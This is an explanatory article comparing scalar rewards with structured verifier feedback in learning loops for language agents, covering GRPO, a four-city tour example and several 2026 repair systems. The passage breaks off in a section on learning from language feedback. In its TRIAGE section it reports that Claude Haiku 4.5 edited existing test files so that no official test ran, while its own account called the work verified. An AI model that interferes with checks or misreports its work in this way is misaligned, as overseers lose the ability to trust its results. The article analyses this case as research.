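# Structured verifier feedback versus scalar rewards in learning loops for language agents

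## The learning loop and its two kinds of feedback

A language agent is a language model that runs in a loop in which it acts, receives the result and acts again. To improve at a task by trial and error, it needs something to score or describe each attempt. The simplest option is a program that returns a scalar reward, a single number that is often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A program that checks an attempt usually computes more than this number, so it can instead return structured feedback, a report with separate parts such as which check failed, where it failed, what value the attempt produced and what value the task required.

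The natural expectation that an agent learns faster from a verifier's report than from a scalar reward needs testing. A report may be wrong or may describe a symptom far from its cause, and an agent can sometimes succeed without one by simply trying again. The same error message can also be added to the next prompt, saved in a file of lessons or used to update the model's weights, and it may help in one of these places without helping in the others.

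### One turn of the loop

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), a framework for describing language agents, sets out their basic cycle. The agent plans by reasoning and looking things up in memory, then selects an action that affects either the outside world or its own long-term memory. A learning loop adds a verifier, which is a program or model outside the agent that checks its attempts. The agent receives a task and makes an attempt, the verifier returns feedback, and a correction follows before the agent tries again.

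The clearest examples come from programming. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a message from its coding environment that reports a division by zero at line 73 of the solution file and lists the last input the program ran on. The scalar reward for that attempt is 0, the same as for a program that runs without errors but prints the wrong answer, or one that runs out of memory.

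*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) studies a larger loop of the same kind, in which an agent improves its solution to a task over many rounds. In each round, the agent first chooses whether to develop a new approach, refine its current solution or debug a failure in it. One component picks useful skills from a library. Another, the coder, reads the task, some standing rules, the chosen skills and a record of earlier attempts, within a fixed budget of 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It then writes the next solution. The benchmark's evaluator runs that solution and returns task-specific feedback. A skill writer then records lessons from the round, but may add no new skill.

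### What a correction can change

The simplest correction changes only the context of the next attempt. The code around the model adds the feedback to the prompt before the model tries again. The feedback affects the model only while it remains in the prompt.

A correction can also change a text or program that the agent reuses, such as a standing prompt, a memory file, a tool, or the harness (the code that builds the prompts, runs the tools and checks the outputs). *EvoDS* (2026), which presents a data science agent, attributes the popularity of this approach to the large number of parameters in a modern model, which makes it attractive to improve everything else first. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) describes Voyager, a 2023 agent that keeps a growing library of executable skills and retrieves them for later tasks.

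Finally, a correction can change the model's weights through training. The change affects everything the model does afterwards, without needing a reminder in the prompt.

The same feedback can be used for several of these corrections. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent resolving an issue in a software repository. The agent writes a patch, runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises the patch, so the messages affect its context. Later, engineers collect the successful and failed runs and train the model on them, which changes its weights.

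Some authors classify corrections by the component they change, and others only by whether they change the model or the surrounding code. Classifying them by how long they last helps predict how much damage a bad correction does. A misleading message in a prompt spoils one episode, but a misleading lesson in memory can spoil every attempt that retrieves it, a hazard that Tayal and colleagues also note. The choice of what to correct therefore matters, and some systems base it on the feedback. In *EGL-SCA*, Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2026) use a verifier that returns evidence in several parts, and they route each failure to the agent's instructions or to its tools.

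### Content and format are separate questions

The word "structured" can blur the difference between how much information feedback carries and whether it is written as prose or as named fields. These two properties can vary independently, so an experiment that changes both at once cannot show which change affected the results.

The form of feedback doesn't determine how much information it carries. In *LLF-Bench*, Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues (2023) present eight sets of tasks, from poem writing to robot control, in which an agent learns from language alone. They observe that ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the feedback always reads "You've received a reward of X." This feedback is prose, but it carries only one number. A record can likewise have a named field, such as "status" with the value "fail", and carry only one bit. The plain sentence "row three sums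 to 14 and should sum to 15" has no fields, yet it gives a location, an observed value and an expected value.

Cheng and colleagues control the content and wording of feedback separately. Following education research, they divide content into ratings of current performance, explanations of what was wrong with past behaviour, and suggestions for what to do in future. An experimenter can switch each type on or off. For wording, they wrote sets of paraphrases, because language models sometimes respond quite differently to sentences that mean the same thing.

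*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) compares error reports that give repair details in prose with reports that give the same details in named fields, then removes the list of acceptable alternatives while keeping the fields. In this usage, feedback is structured if it has identifiable parts, regardless of the punctuation around them.

### Training on the number alone

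The standard way to train a model's weights on a verifier's output discards everything except the score. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this method *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. Earlier training from human feedback relied on a reward model, a second neural network that learns to score outputs. RLVR replaces the reward model with a verification function, such as a program that compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one. In the *Tulu 3* version, training maximises the verifier's score minus a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

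A score by itself does not settle how training should treat an attempt. Is a pass impressive, or does the model pass this problem every time? Older methods answer by training another large model to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper answer, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the average reward of the group serves as the expectation. In its simple form, the rule is:

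advantage of an attempt = its reward − the mean reward of its group

The advantage sets how strongly training makes an attempt more likely (if positive) or less likely (if negative). Suppose a model makes four attempts and only one passes. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. Subtracting the mean from each reward gives the successful attempt an advantage of 0.75 and each failure an advantage of −0.25.

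| Rewards | Mean | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50, −0.50, −0.50 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Even if the attempts failed for four different reasons and the verifier printed all of them, the formula doesn't use that information.

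Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call a group of attempts at a problem silent when all its rewards are equal. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G attempts is silent with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a problem that the model solves a quarter of the time, a group of four is silent about 32% of the time. Bay and Yearick also applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates for one fairly small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The share of problems that would yield a silent group is 59% at a group size of four, 44% at eight, and 17% at 64.

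These figures overstate how much richer feedback could help, because a group also gives no signal when every attempt passes, and then there is no failure to diagnose. On Big-Math, the model solved 7.2% of the problems in all 64 recorded attempts and never solved 4.0%. The problems it never solved are the hardest case for a scalar reward, because sampling more attempts does not help with them, and neither does discarding groups that give no signal and drawing new ones, as some variants of GRPO do.

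The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example with one success, the advantages become about 1.73 and −0.58. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues for dropping the division because it gives extra weight to questions that almost every attempt solves or almost every attempt fails. Whether that is a flaw depends on the goal. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, the extra weight raised the mean solve rate on the hardest quarter of problems from 0.88 to 0.99. Their simulated learner had only one adjustable number per problem, so the result may not carry over to a real model. The division does not help a group of four failures, because every advantage is already zero.

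Another limit of GRPO is that it gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If a failed program has 200 tokens and one of them is wrong, all 200 get −0.25. GRPO doesn't try to work out which step, token or component within an attempt caused the failure, a problem called credit assignment.

A scalar reward can locate errors statistically, but this takes many attempts. Bay and Yearick show that the update for a group always reduces to a contrast, which is the average direction that favours the correct attempts minus the average direction that favours the incorrect ones. For rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 and the simple rule, the step is 3/16 of that contrast. Features that the correct and incorrect attempts share tend to cancel, and over many groups the features that matter stand out. Using the divided form, Bay and Yearick calculate how many attempts capture 95% of the average update that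 a very large group would give. A problem that the model solves half the time needs 11 attempts, and one that it solves one time in twenty needs 69.

Hübotter and colleagues regard the single score as an information bottleneck and propose training the model on the predictions it makes after reading the error message. This view fits the formula but does not establish how much of the discarded information a model can use.

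### Where the two kinds of feedback came from

The argument for scalar rewards is older than language agents. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal. In 2021 Sutton and three co-authors proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) responded by defending methods that keep several objectives separate. In 2023, three systems gave models feedback in words without changing their weights. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a model writes a short reflection on each failure and reads it before the next trial. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*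 (2023) returns the results of failed unit tests to the model that wrote the code.

The reward hypothesis is compatible with these systems. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proves exactly when the hypothesis holds. The preferences behind a goal must satisfy the four classical axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, plus a fifth, which requires that adding the same step to the front of two histories scales the strength of preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. The theorem is about expressing goals, so a scalar reward might express a task's goal perfectly and still be a slow way to find out why an attempt missed it.

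In most of the tasks Shinn and colleagues used to test Reflexion, the evaluator returns only a score or a success flag. The model infers its reflection from that score or flag and the failed attempt, so the reflection contains no new measurement, but it still helped. The agent completed 130 of 134 simulated household tasks, while an agent that retried without reflecting stopped improving after six or seven trials. On 100 questions that require reasoning over several documents, adding the reflection improved results by 8 percentage points over showing the agent only its latest failed attempt.

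In *Self-Refine*, specific criticism beat generic criticism in the three tasks where Madaan and colleagues compared them. It scored 27.5 against 26.0 in making code faster, and 43.2 against 31.2 in reversing the sentiment of a text. The whole procedure gained almost nothing in mathematics, where GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%, and in 94% of cases ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. The gain rose above five points when an external source could identify whether the current answer was wrong, so one reliable bit from outside the model helped more here than the model's own written criticism.

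Tayal and colleagues searched for papers that mention terms such as "self-correction" and "verbal feedback", and found growth from a handful in early 2020 to several hundred by 2026. The count covers much more than reports from verifiers, because their definition of verbal reinforcement learning also includes self-criticism, debate between models, and human preferences that training later compresses into a number. They also say that the field has no formal guarantees and that it is still unclear when verbal feedback lets an agent learn from fewer attempts.

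## What a structured verifier reports and how the report selects the update

A verifier's report can guide a correction only if different causes of failure produce different reports. Yuan and colleagues' EGL-SCA system routes failures to an agent's instructions or its tools, using five kinds of evidence: schema validity, feasibility, exactness, behaviour on hidden tests, and error messages from running code. Each kind rules out only some of the possible causes.

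### Four failures on a four-city tour

Suppose an agent must find the cheapest round trip that starts at city A and visits B, C and D once each, a small case of the travelling salesman problem (TSP). The agent reads the distances from a written description, passes them to a solver program, and returns a tour with its cost. The distances are:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 4 | 8 | 6 |
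| B | 4 | – | 5 | 6 |
| C | 8 | 5 | – | 3 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 3 | – |

Ignoring direction, there are three possible tours. A-B-C-D-A costs 18, A-B-D-C-A costs 21, and A-C-B-D-A costs 25. Four attempts fail in different ways:

- One answer gives the cost as 18 but leaves out the tour.
- One answer is A-B-C-B-A, which repeats B and never reaches D.
- One answer is A-B-D-C-A, a legal tour that costs 21.
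- One attempt produces no answer, because the solver crashed while looking up the distance from D to A.

A pass-or-fail reward scores all four 0.

Schema validity is whether an output has the required fields, types and format. The answer without a tour fails this check, which suggests a fault in the agent's instructions for writing answers or in the code that reads them. The failure doesn't show whether the agent can find good routes. The cost of 18 is correct, so the agent may well have found the best tour and left it out.

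Feasibility is whether an answer satisfies every constraint of the task, even if a better answer exists. A-B-C-B-A is infeasible because it visits B twice. Its format is correct, which rules out a formatting error, but the agent may have missed the rule about visiting each city once, or the solver may not enforce it. The tour's legs also happen to add up to 18, so a verifier that compared only totals would pass it.

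*GraphArena* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of graph problems, guards against this kind of accident by requiring the whole path or set of nodes. Its checker first extracts the proposed solution and labels the answer missing if it finds none. It then tests whether the solution is feasible and, if so, compares its score with the optimum from an exhaustive search. One example asks for the largest group of authors who have all worked with one another. The model Llama3-8b named four authors, which is the correct number, but they had not all worked with one another.

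Their results also show how much information a pass-or-fail score can lose. On small graphs, in a class of hard problems that includes the TSP, GPT-4o gave an optimal answer 47.3% of the time and a legal answer 77.0% of the time. About 30% of its answers were therefore legal but not optimal, and a 0/1 score would give them the same 0 as illegal answers. On larger graphs, 6.3% of its answers were optimal and 53.4% were legal. The models tested are now old, but this limitation of the score doesn't depend on the model.

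Exactness is whether an answer is the correct or optimal one. The tour that costs 21 fails only this check, so its format and its legality are fine. Several causes remain:

- The agent may have copied the distance between A and D as 16 instead of 6. A-B-D-C-A is then the cheapest tour on the map it passed on, and a perfect solver would return it.
- The agent may have picked a solver that returns any legal tour.
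- The agent may have picked an exact solver that has a bug.

The exactness check reports 21 against 18 in each case. It also requires knowing the optimum, which is difficult outside training.

Hidden tests are checks whose results the agent does not see. They are most useful for judging a tool that the agent will use again. For example, a solver that lists the cities in alphabetical order returns A-B-C-D-A here and passes every check above, but it would fail on most other maps. A tool that passes the visible task but fails hidden ones probably fits the example instead of solving the general problem, and the visible task alone cannot reveal this.

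Execution errors give the most specific location, often a line number and a missing value. Even so, the crash in the example could be repaired in two ways: the solver could look up each pair of cities in either order, or the agent could supply the distances in both directions. A crash can also come from outside the agent. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, found that when the tool layer is broken, a retry fetches the same broken result. In Dubey's tests, those runs ended in escalation instead of recovery, and intervening helped by ending them sooner.

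| Attempt | First failed check | Evidence | First repair to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 18, no tour | Schema validity | Tour field missing | Instructions for writing the answer |
| A-B-C-B-A | Feasibility | B appears twice, D is absent | How the agent states the constraint to the solver |
| A-B-D-C-A | Exactness | Cost 21, best is 18 | Choice of solver, once the distances are confirmed |
| No answer | Execution | No entry for D to A | The solver's code |

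The order of the checks matters because an early failure can prevent later checks from running. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for diagnosing failed bug fixes that accounts for this. The system gives each failure the first label that fits, in a fixed order that starts with the failures that make others impossible to observe. For example, a rejected call to the model comes before an exhausted budget, and both come before a patch that ran and was wrong.

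### How EGL-SCA chooses an update

Yuan and colleagues train EGL-SCA (Evolving Graph Learning via Structural Credit Assignment) on 19 families of graph problems written in ordinary language. For each problem, the agent must reconstruct a structured version of the task (the graph, the question and the constraints), find a suitable tool, run it and return an answer. A program generates the training problems, so the verifier has the true structure and a reference answer, while the agent receives only the text.

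The system divides the agent into instructions and tools. The instructions cover parsing the text, retrieving tools, following the required order of steps, and building valid inputs for a tool. These activities are parts of one policy and do not need separate models. A tool consists of a program and a description of when it applies, including the constraints it supports and whether it returns an exact answer or only a feasible one.

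A typed task interface defines each family of problems by listing the required fields, the optional fields and what counts as correct. For the TSP, the agent must supply the cities, the connections between them and whether those connections run in one direction. Distances are optional. The output must be an exact tour or a certificate that none exists. A program can use this list to detect a missing field without interpreting the agent's reasoning.

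After a failure, the system considers three error measures:

- **Parsing error** is the discrepancy between the agent's reconstruction of the task and the true structure.
- **Selection error** is the incompatibility between the chosen tool and the reconstructed task.
- **Tool-logic error** is the failure that remains when the verifier compares the answer with the reference.

The routing rule assigns the failure to the earliest stage that clearly went wrong. If parsing failed, the system updates the instructions. If parsing succeeded but the tool does not suit the task, the system updates tool selection. If the tool suits the task but still fails, the system repairs it. If the evidence is inconclusive, the system changes nothing. The implementation approximates the error measures by applying thresholds to the verifier's evidence and the record of the attempt.

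In the four-city task, this rule separates the causes that the exactness check could not. If the agent read 6 as 16, the reconstructed map differs from the true map, and the system edits the instructions. Without that comparison, it might rewrite a solver that works. If the reconstructed map is right and the tool is guaranteed to return only a legal tour, the system changes how the agent selects tools. It edits the solver only if the reconstructed map is right and the solver was supposed to be exact.

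Failures routed to the instructions can still need different edits, depending on whether the agent made a parsing mistake or built a tool input badly. EGL-SCA therefore has separate repair operators for parsing, retrieval, step order and tool input format. Another operator repairs or creates tools, and the last leaves the agent unchanged.

The training log contains a real case similar to the missing tour. In the first episode, the agent answered a TSP problem directly, without first recording the cities, connections and starting point in the required structure. The system routed the failure to the instructions. By the end of training, the prompt had gained three rules: the agent must build the full structured input before any tool call, a tool run counts only if it includes that input, and the agent must copy certain values exactly in one family of problems. None of them describes an algorithm,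 because the algorithms are in the tools.

In a later case, the agent parsed a problem correctly but chose a solver whose output did not match. The system changed the retrieval rule, and the agent then avoided that solver on problems in the same family.

A candidate program enters the toolbox only after it passes the verifier. In the second training episode, the agent had no tool for finding a pattern inside a directed graph, so it wrote one. The program passed both the public and the hidden checks, and the agent reused it on later problems.

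Finally, the system must decide which versions of the agent to keep. It treats a set of instructions and the tools available to it as a pair, and scores each pair on four measures:

- success on validation problems;
- generality across types of problem;
- protocol reliability, meaning how dependably the agent follows the required steps;
- parsimony, which favours concise and stable behaviour.

The method uses Pareto selection, which discards a pair only if another pair is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Suppose one pair has a success rate of 0.90 and a reliability of 0.80, another has 0.85 and 0.95, and they tie on the other measures. Pareto selection keeps both, whereas a single weighted score would drop one, possibly the one that later edits could have improved most. Yuan and colleagues still have to freeze one pair for the final evaluation, so the method only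 postpones the choice between measures.

### What routing added

Yuan and colleagues used the small model gpt-5.4-nano throughout. They tested the frozen agent on 200 cases from each of four benchmarks, with one attempt per case and no new tools. The main results come from one training seed (a seed fixes the random choices in a run). The table compares the full system with a version without routing.

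| Measure | Full system | Without routing |
|---|---|---|
| Success on GraphInstruct | 0.920 | 0.875 |
| Success on GraphArena | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Success on NLGraph | 0.970 | 0.930 |
| Success on G-Real | 0.795 | 0.780 |
| Average success | 0.920 | 0.895 |
| Protocol reliability in training | 0.936 | 0.788 |
| Accepted instruction changes | 2 | 22 |
| Packaged tools | 27 | 39 |

The difference in average success is 20 cases out of 800. If the two sets of results were independent samples, a standard test would give a p-value of about 0.08, without accounting for variation between training runs. Restricting other parts of the system reduced average success more. It fell to 0.876 when the toolbox could not grow, to 0.860 when the instructions could not change, and to 0.380 when the agent had no tools.

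Yuan and colleagues put more weight on the training measures. They describe the version without routing as thrashing, because it rewrites instructions that worked when the fault is in a tool, and it accumulates overlapping tools. The drop in protocol reliability fits this account.

The counts of instruction changes are weaker evidence than they seem, because much of the difference between 2 with routing and 22 without it may come from one seed or from how changes were counted. In an appendix, Yuan and colleagues repeat the training with routing on three more seeds and a shorter budget of 150 episodes. Average success was 92.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so the overall result is stable. But these runs made 17, 22 and 20 instruction changes, about as many as the single run without routing. The main table counts only accepted changes and the appendix may count all of them, which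 could explain why the appendix counts are so much higher than 2. The version without routing has no repeat runs.

The experiment also doesn't compare structured feedback with a scalar reward. The version without routing still has a verifier that returns detailed evidence, and lacks only the rule that assigns each failure to a component. Separating the two effects would take three versions of the same agent:

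1. a version that receives only pass or fail;
2. a version that receives the full report and may edit anything;
3. a version that receives the full report and routes each failure.

The paper compares the last two but not the first with the second, which would measure the value of the report itself. The prompting baselines cannot replace that comparison because they had no tools, and removing tools alone lowers EGL-SCA to 0.380.

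Another limit is that computing the parsing error requires the true structure of the task, which is available in training because a program generated the problem. A delivery company's agent that reads a customer's email has no such reference, so the system could still detect a missing field but not a distance recorded as 16 instead of 6. The benchmark results avoid this problem because the agent no longer learns during the evaluation, so they do not show that the same routing would work for an agent that keeps learning after deployment.

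### Patching one step of a web skill

*ContractSkill* (Lu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to web agents, where the verifier can often check a page without knowing the full solution. It addresses a weakness of skills, the reusable procedures that a model writes for itself. A skill written as loose text seldom states what must be true before a step or what should change after it. When the skill fails, the model usually rewrites the whole text or abandons it.

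ContractSkill converts the text into a contract with a goal, preconditions, steps, postconditions, recovery rules and a test for when to stop. Each step names a page element, an action, any values to enter and the expected result. When a run fails, the verifier returns the number of the failed step, an error code and the evidence from that part of the run. Most of the codes suggest a particular patch:

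| What the code reports | Matching patch |
|---|---|
| The page element was not found | Replace the description of the element |
| The page was in the wrong state for the step | Add the missing precondition |
| The action finished without the expected result | Add the missing evidence of completion |
| The page does not accept the value entered | Correct the value |

Another code indicates a loop or an exhausted step budget, and another patch adds a fallback action, such as closing a pop-up. In one example, a skill found the right post on a website but stopped there. The verifier located the failure after the search stage, and the repair added only the missing click and the answer.

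The system uses the detailed report to propose a patch. It keeps the patch only if doing so raises a scalar score, which is the success rate minus penalties for the resources used to run the skill and for the size of the patch.

Lu and colleagues tested the models GLM-4.6V and Qwen3.5-Plus on the benchmarks VisualWebArena, which has realistic websites, and MiniWoB, which has small controlled pages.

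| Success rate (%) | GLM, VisualWebArena | Qwen, VisualWebArena | GLM, MiniWoB | Qwen, MiniWoB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 12.5 | 28.1 | 61.5 | 56.5 |
| Self-written skill, no repair | 9.4 | 10.9 | 66.5 | 60.5 |
| ContractSkill | 28.1 | 37.5 | 77.5 | 81.0 |

On VisualWebArena, the agent did worse with an unrepaired skill than with no skill, apparently because the skill committed it to a wrong procedure early and cut off exploration. However, the percentages don't match the described sample size. Lu and colleagues describe 100 tasks and three runs, but a 12.5% success rate over 300 evaluations would mean 37.5 successes. The percentages fit totals of 32 or 64 cases instead, and with so few cases the differences are much less certain.

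The MiniWoB experiments are more informative about the verifier's report because they remove parts of the method separately. Without fault localisation, success fell from 77.5% to 65.0% for GLM and from 81.0% to 70.0% for Qwen. When the model was given the fault's location but could edit anything, the rates were 68.5% and 70.5%. A free-form rewrite of the failed skill, with no contract, error codes or location, reached 62.0% and 60.5%. This was no better than leaving the skill unrepaired, so a second chance to write the skill does not explain the full method's gain.

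This is stronger evidence for a localised report than the routing comparison in EGL-SCA, but it doesn't compare conditions that differ only in whether the model sees a score or a report. The gain is also narrow. The benchmark has 20 task types, so each contributes five percentage points, and the clearest improvements came from two login tasks and one menu task. On another type, the agent did better without a skill.

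A skill repaired by one model can also help another. When one model used skills that the other had repaired, it succeeded on 80.4% of the VisualWebArena tasks tested, compared with 32.6% when it used skills it had written itself. The test included only tasks that at least one of the two models had already solved, so the figures do not apply to the whole benchmark.

### Routing without the true task structure

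Dubey uses three checks that need no reference answer. The first recomputes a stated total from the tool results the agent received, the second confirms that the agent made every call the task requires, and the third tests whether a tool's result has a shape that the tool can return. At the usual sampling temperature, the first check caught 60% of failures and the first two together caught 96%, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. On 120 later runs with the checks frozen, the figures were 54% and 93%, again with no false alarms.

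Checks like these would catch the repeated city in the example and could also catch a wrong sum. They could not show that a legal tour's cost of 21 is too high. Dubey reports the same limit for telemetry, which cannot reveal a wrong number that looks plausible. Detecting one requires an outside reference.

Finding the cause of a failure is harder than detecting it. Dubey cites 2025 work by Shaokun Zhang and colleagues in which automatic methods identified the agent responsible for a team's failure 53.5% of the time and the responsible step only 14.2% of the time. Systems that diagnose failures from the record of a run have to work with this uncertainty.

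*From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents HarnessFix, a system that records which earlier message in a run supplied each part of a later one and what caused the harness to move from step to step. It traces the failure backwards along these links and maps the responsible steps to one of seven layers of the harness, such as the tool interface, memory or verification. Each layer has its own list of permitted repairs. HarnessFix accepts a patch only if it fixes the target flaw on separate validation tasks without breaking too many other tasks.

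One of their cases challenges the rule of starting with the earliest fault. An agent tried to request a payment but left out the recipient's email address. The harness caught the resulting error but recorded the step as a success, and the agent then declared the task complete. The earliest fault is the missing address, but the repair plan instead makes the harness show such errors to the agent and require evidence of a real payment request before the task can end. This should help with any request that fails silently, whatever the original mistake. Starting with the earliest fault is a good way to look for the cause, but changing a later check may be a more durable repair.

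HarnessFix raised task completion by 5.9 to 18.4 percentage points over the original harnesses, across four benchmarks and five models. With GPT-5 mini, it also beat Meta-Harness, a method that rewrites harness code using earlier scores and traces, by 2.6 to 5.0 points. Meta-Harness is a more relevant baseline than the original harness because it also learns from failures. But the margins are small for the size of the tests. On the command-line benchmark, which had 34 test tasks, three points is about one task.

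Yang and colleagues treat the diagnosis as advice. Their system, TRIAGE, sends evidence about failed bug fixes to a model that can edit the agent's prompt, memory, tools or hooks (code that intervenes at a chosen moment in a run). Each edit comes with a prediction of which tasks it will fix and which it may break. The system tests the prediction in the next round, so it usually reverts an edit based on a wrong diagnosis after one round.

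The paper's best example of a misleading score of 0 comes from Claude Haiku 4.5 on C++ projects, where 16 of the first 18 failures had the same cause. The agent had fixed the bug correctly but had also added its own tests to existing test files. When the grader tried to install its official tests in the same files, the changes conflicted and no test ran. The score doesn't reveal this, and neither does the agent's own account of the run, which treats the work as verified. The system added a rule against editing test files, and success on the 20 development tasks rose from 10.0% to 62.5%. Adding a hook that reminds the agent to run the failing test raised it to 72.5%. On 50 separate tasks, the final harness solved 87.1%, compared with 12.9% for the original.

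After the first edit, the overall score rose sharply, but the evaluation confirmed only one of the predicted fixes and recorded four as missed. This is also a favourable case. Across eight programming languages and three models, the harness made almost no difference for Python, or for GPT-5-mini in any language. The largest group of failures, 38.7% of 4,582, consisted of patches that ran but were wrong. Yang and colleagues deliberately leave this group unrouted because the label doesn't show what to change. They ran each setting once and did not separate the effect of routing from that of the rest of the loop.

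The C++ failures came partly from how the grader worked, and sometimes the verifier is wrong. In the training system for tool-using agents described in *WEFT* (2026), an attribution agent separates failures of the model from faults in the environment, the task or the verifier. Another agent then revises only the faulty component, so the system doesn't keep correcting the model when it has done nothing wrong. One warning sign is a disagreement between the scores from executable checks and from a written rubric.

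All of these systems assume that identifying the cause leads to a better repair. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RESKILL*, tested part of that assumption with three small models in a simulated household and a crafting game. The models repaired their skills after failed runs, in one of three ways:

- **Direct repair:** the model reads the failed run and writes a patch.
- **Hypothesis repair:** the model first lists possible causes, then writes a patch.
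- **RESKILL:** the model lists causes and several candidate patches, and marks which causes each patch addresses. The system tries the patch that covers the most likely causes, and adjusts their weights if the retry fails.

In one household task, the agent had to cool a mug, but it cooled an egg and kept examining the mug without picking it up. RESKILL gave a weight of 0.5 to each of two explanations, that the agent had cooled the wrong object and that it had not picked up the mug. A patch instructing the agent to pick up the mug before cooling it covered both explanations, for a total weight of 1.0, and the retry succeeded.

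RESKILL averaged 3.7 points above direct repair and 3.3 above hypothesis repair across the six combinations of model and environment. Listing the causes by itself added only 0.4 points, and in the household tasks it made the results slightly worse for all three models. Much of RESKILL's lead over direct repair came from one model in the crafting game, where the lead was 11.9 points. It averaged 2.1 points in the other five combinations. RESKILL also considered more patches in each round, so some of the gain may come from having more to choose from.

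Direct repair did best when the failed run pointed to one specific correction, such as adding a forgotten action. RESKILL helped most when several causes could explain the failure, because a failed retry shifted weight to the remaining explanations.

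## Why a diagnosis can shorten the search more than a score

Learning from failed attempts is a search in which each piece of feedback rules out some possibilities. Information theory provides a measure of how much each piece can rule out, and a newer theory of learning from language relates the content of feedback to the number of attempts an agent needs.

### The information in a pass or a fail

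One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If an agent passes with probability p, the average information in one result is the entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), a paper on training with pass-or-fail rewards, shows that the average information per reward peaks at one bit, when the agent passes half the time. It falls to 0.54 bits when the agent passes one attempt in eight, and to about 0.08 bits when it passes one in a hundred. The information is also spread unevenly across attempts. At a pass rate of 1%, a pass provides 6.6 bits and each failure less than 0.015.

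The essay *bits per sample*, on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, compares this with showing the learner the right answer, which is worth −log₂ p bits when the pass rate is p. At a pass rate of 1%, that is 6.6 bits every time, about 80 times the average from a pass or fail. As a task gets harder, the learner is less likely to guess the right answer, so seeing it provides more information, while another failure provides less because the learner expected it.

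A verifier's report usually falls somewhere between these extremes, and its length doesn't reliably indicate where. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calculates that a score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, while 1,024 tokens of text from a vocabulary of 150,000 could carry about 17,600 bits. The second figure is also an upper limit. If a verifier returned the same 1,024 tokens after every failure, they would convey only that the attempt had failed.

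Written feedback can carry less information about correctness than the one-bit result of a good test. *DIANOIA* (2026) proves that a written verdict with non-zero error rates always leaves some doubt about whether an answer is correct, whereas a complete and deterministic execution check leaves none. Suppose half of an agent's answers are correct and a critic misjudges one answer in five. The critic's verdict then carries 0.28 bits of information about correctness, and the execution check carries one bit.

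The number of bits in feedback does not determine how much a learner improves, either. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that picking one of eight training runs uses at most three bits of information about the verifier, yet a single bit is enough to choose a perfect candidate over a poor one. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that describes itself as speculative, tries to explain why reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten training steps. It proposes that the few bits in a reward all concern success at the task, while most of the bits in ordinary text prediction do not. The same reasoning applies to a long error trace in which only one line matters.

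The essay also acknowledges that a few bits are enough only when the model is already close to succeeding. Reinforcement learning could not, for example, teach a model a language from scratch. The argument for a diagnosis is therefore strongest on tasks with a low pass rate, where a score carries the least information.

### Different errors with the same score

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *STRIDE* that a chain of reasoning has many dimensions and a score has only one, so attempts with quite different logical errors may receive the same score. In the travelling salesman example, no calculation on the four zeros can recover which tour repeated a city and which was merely too long. The agent can still reread its own attempt and notice that B appears twice, but that diagnosis comes from the agent's reading, which may be mistaken, and not from the verifier.

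The dimension argument is weaker than it looks, because a single number can label any number of different errors. A verifier could return 0.1 for a missing field, 0.2 for a repeated city and 0.3 for a tour that costs too much. But a learner that maximises reward would treat 0.2 as better than 0.1, and might learn to repeat cities instead of omitting fields. The difference between a score and a diagnosis therefore depends partly on whether the learner uses the feedback to rank attempts or to rule out explanations for a failure.

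### Learning without seeing the reward

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) build a theory around this second use in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*. In each round, an agent chooses an action from a finite set and receives feedback in words. The action also earns a reward between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees. They measure the agent's performance by its regret, the sum over all rounds of the gap between the best possible reward and the expected reward of its choice. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

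The environment has a hidden hypothesis, η*, a text that describes the task fully enough to determine the reward and feedback for every action. For a film recommender, it might state that the user enjoys fantasy films from this century. The agent has to narrow down the candidate hypotheses until it knows how to act.

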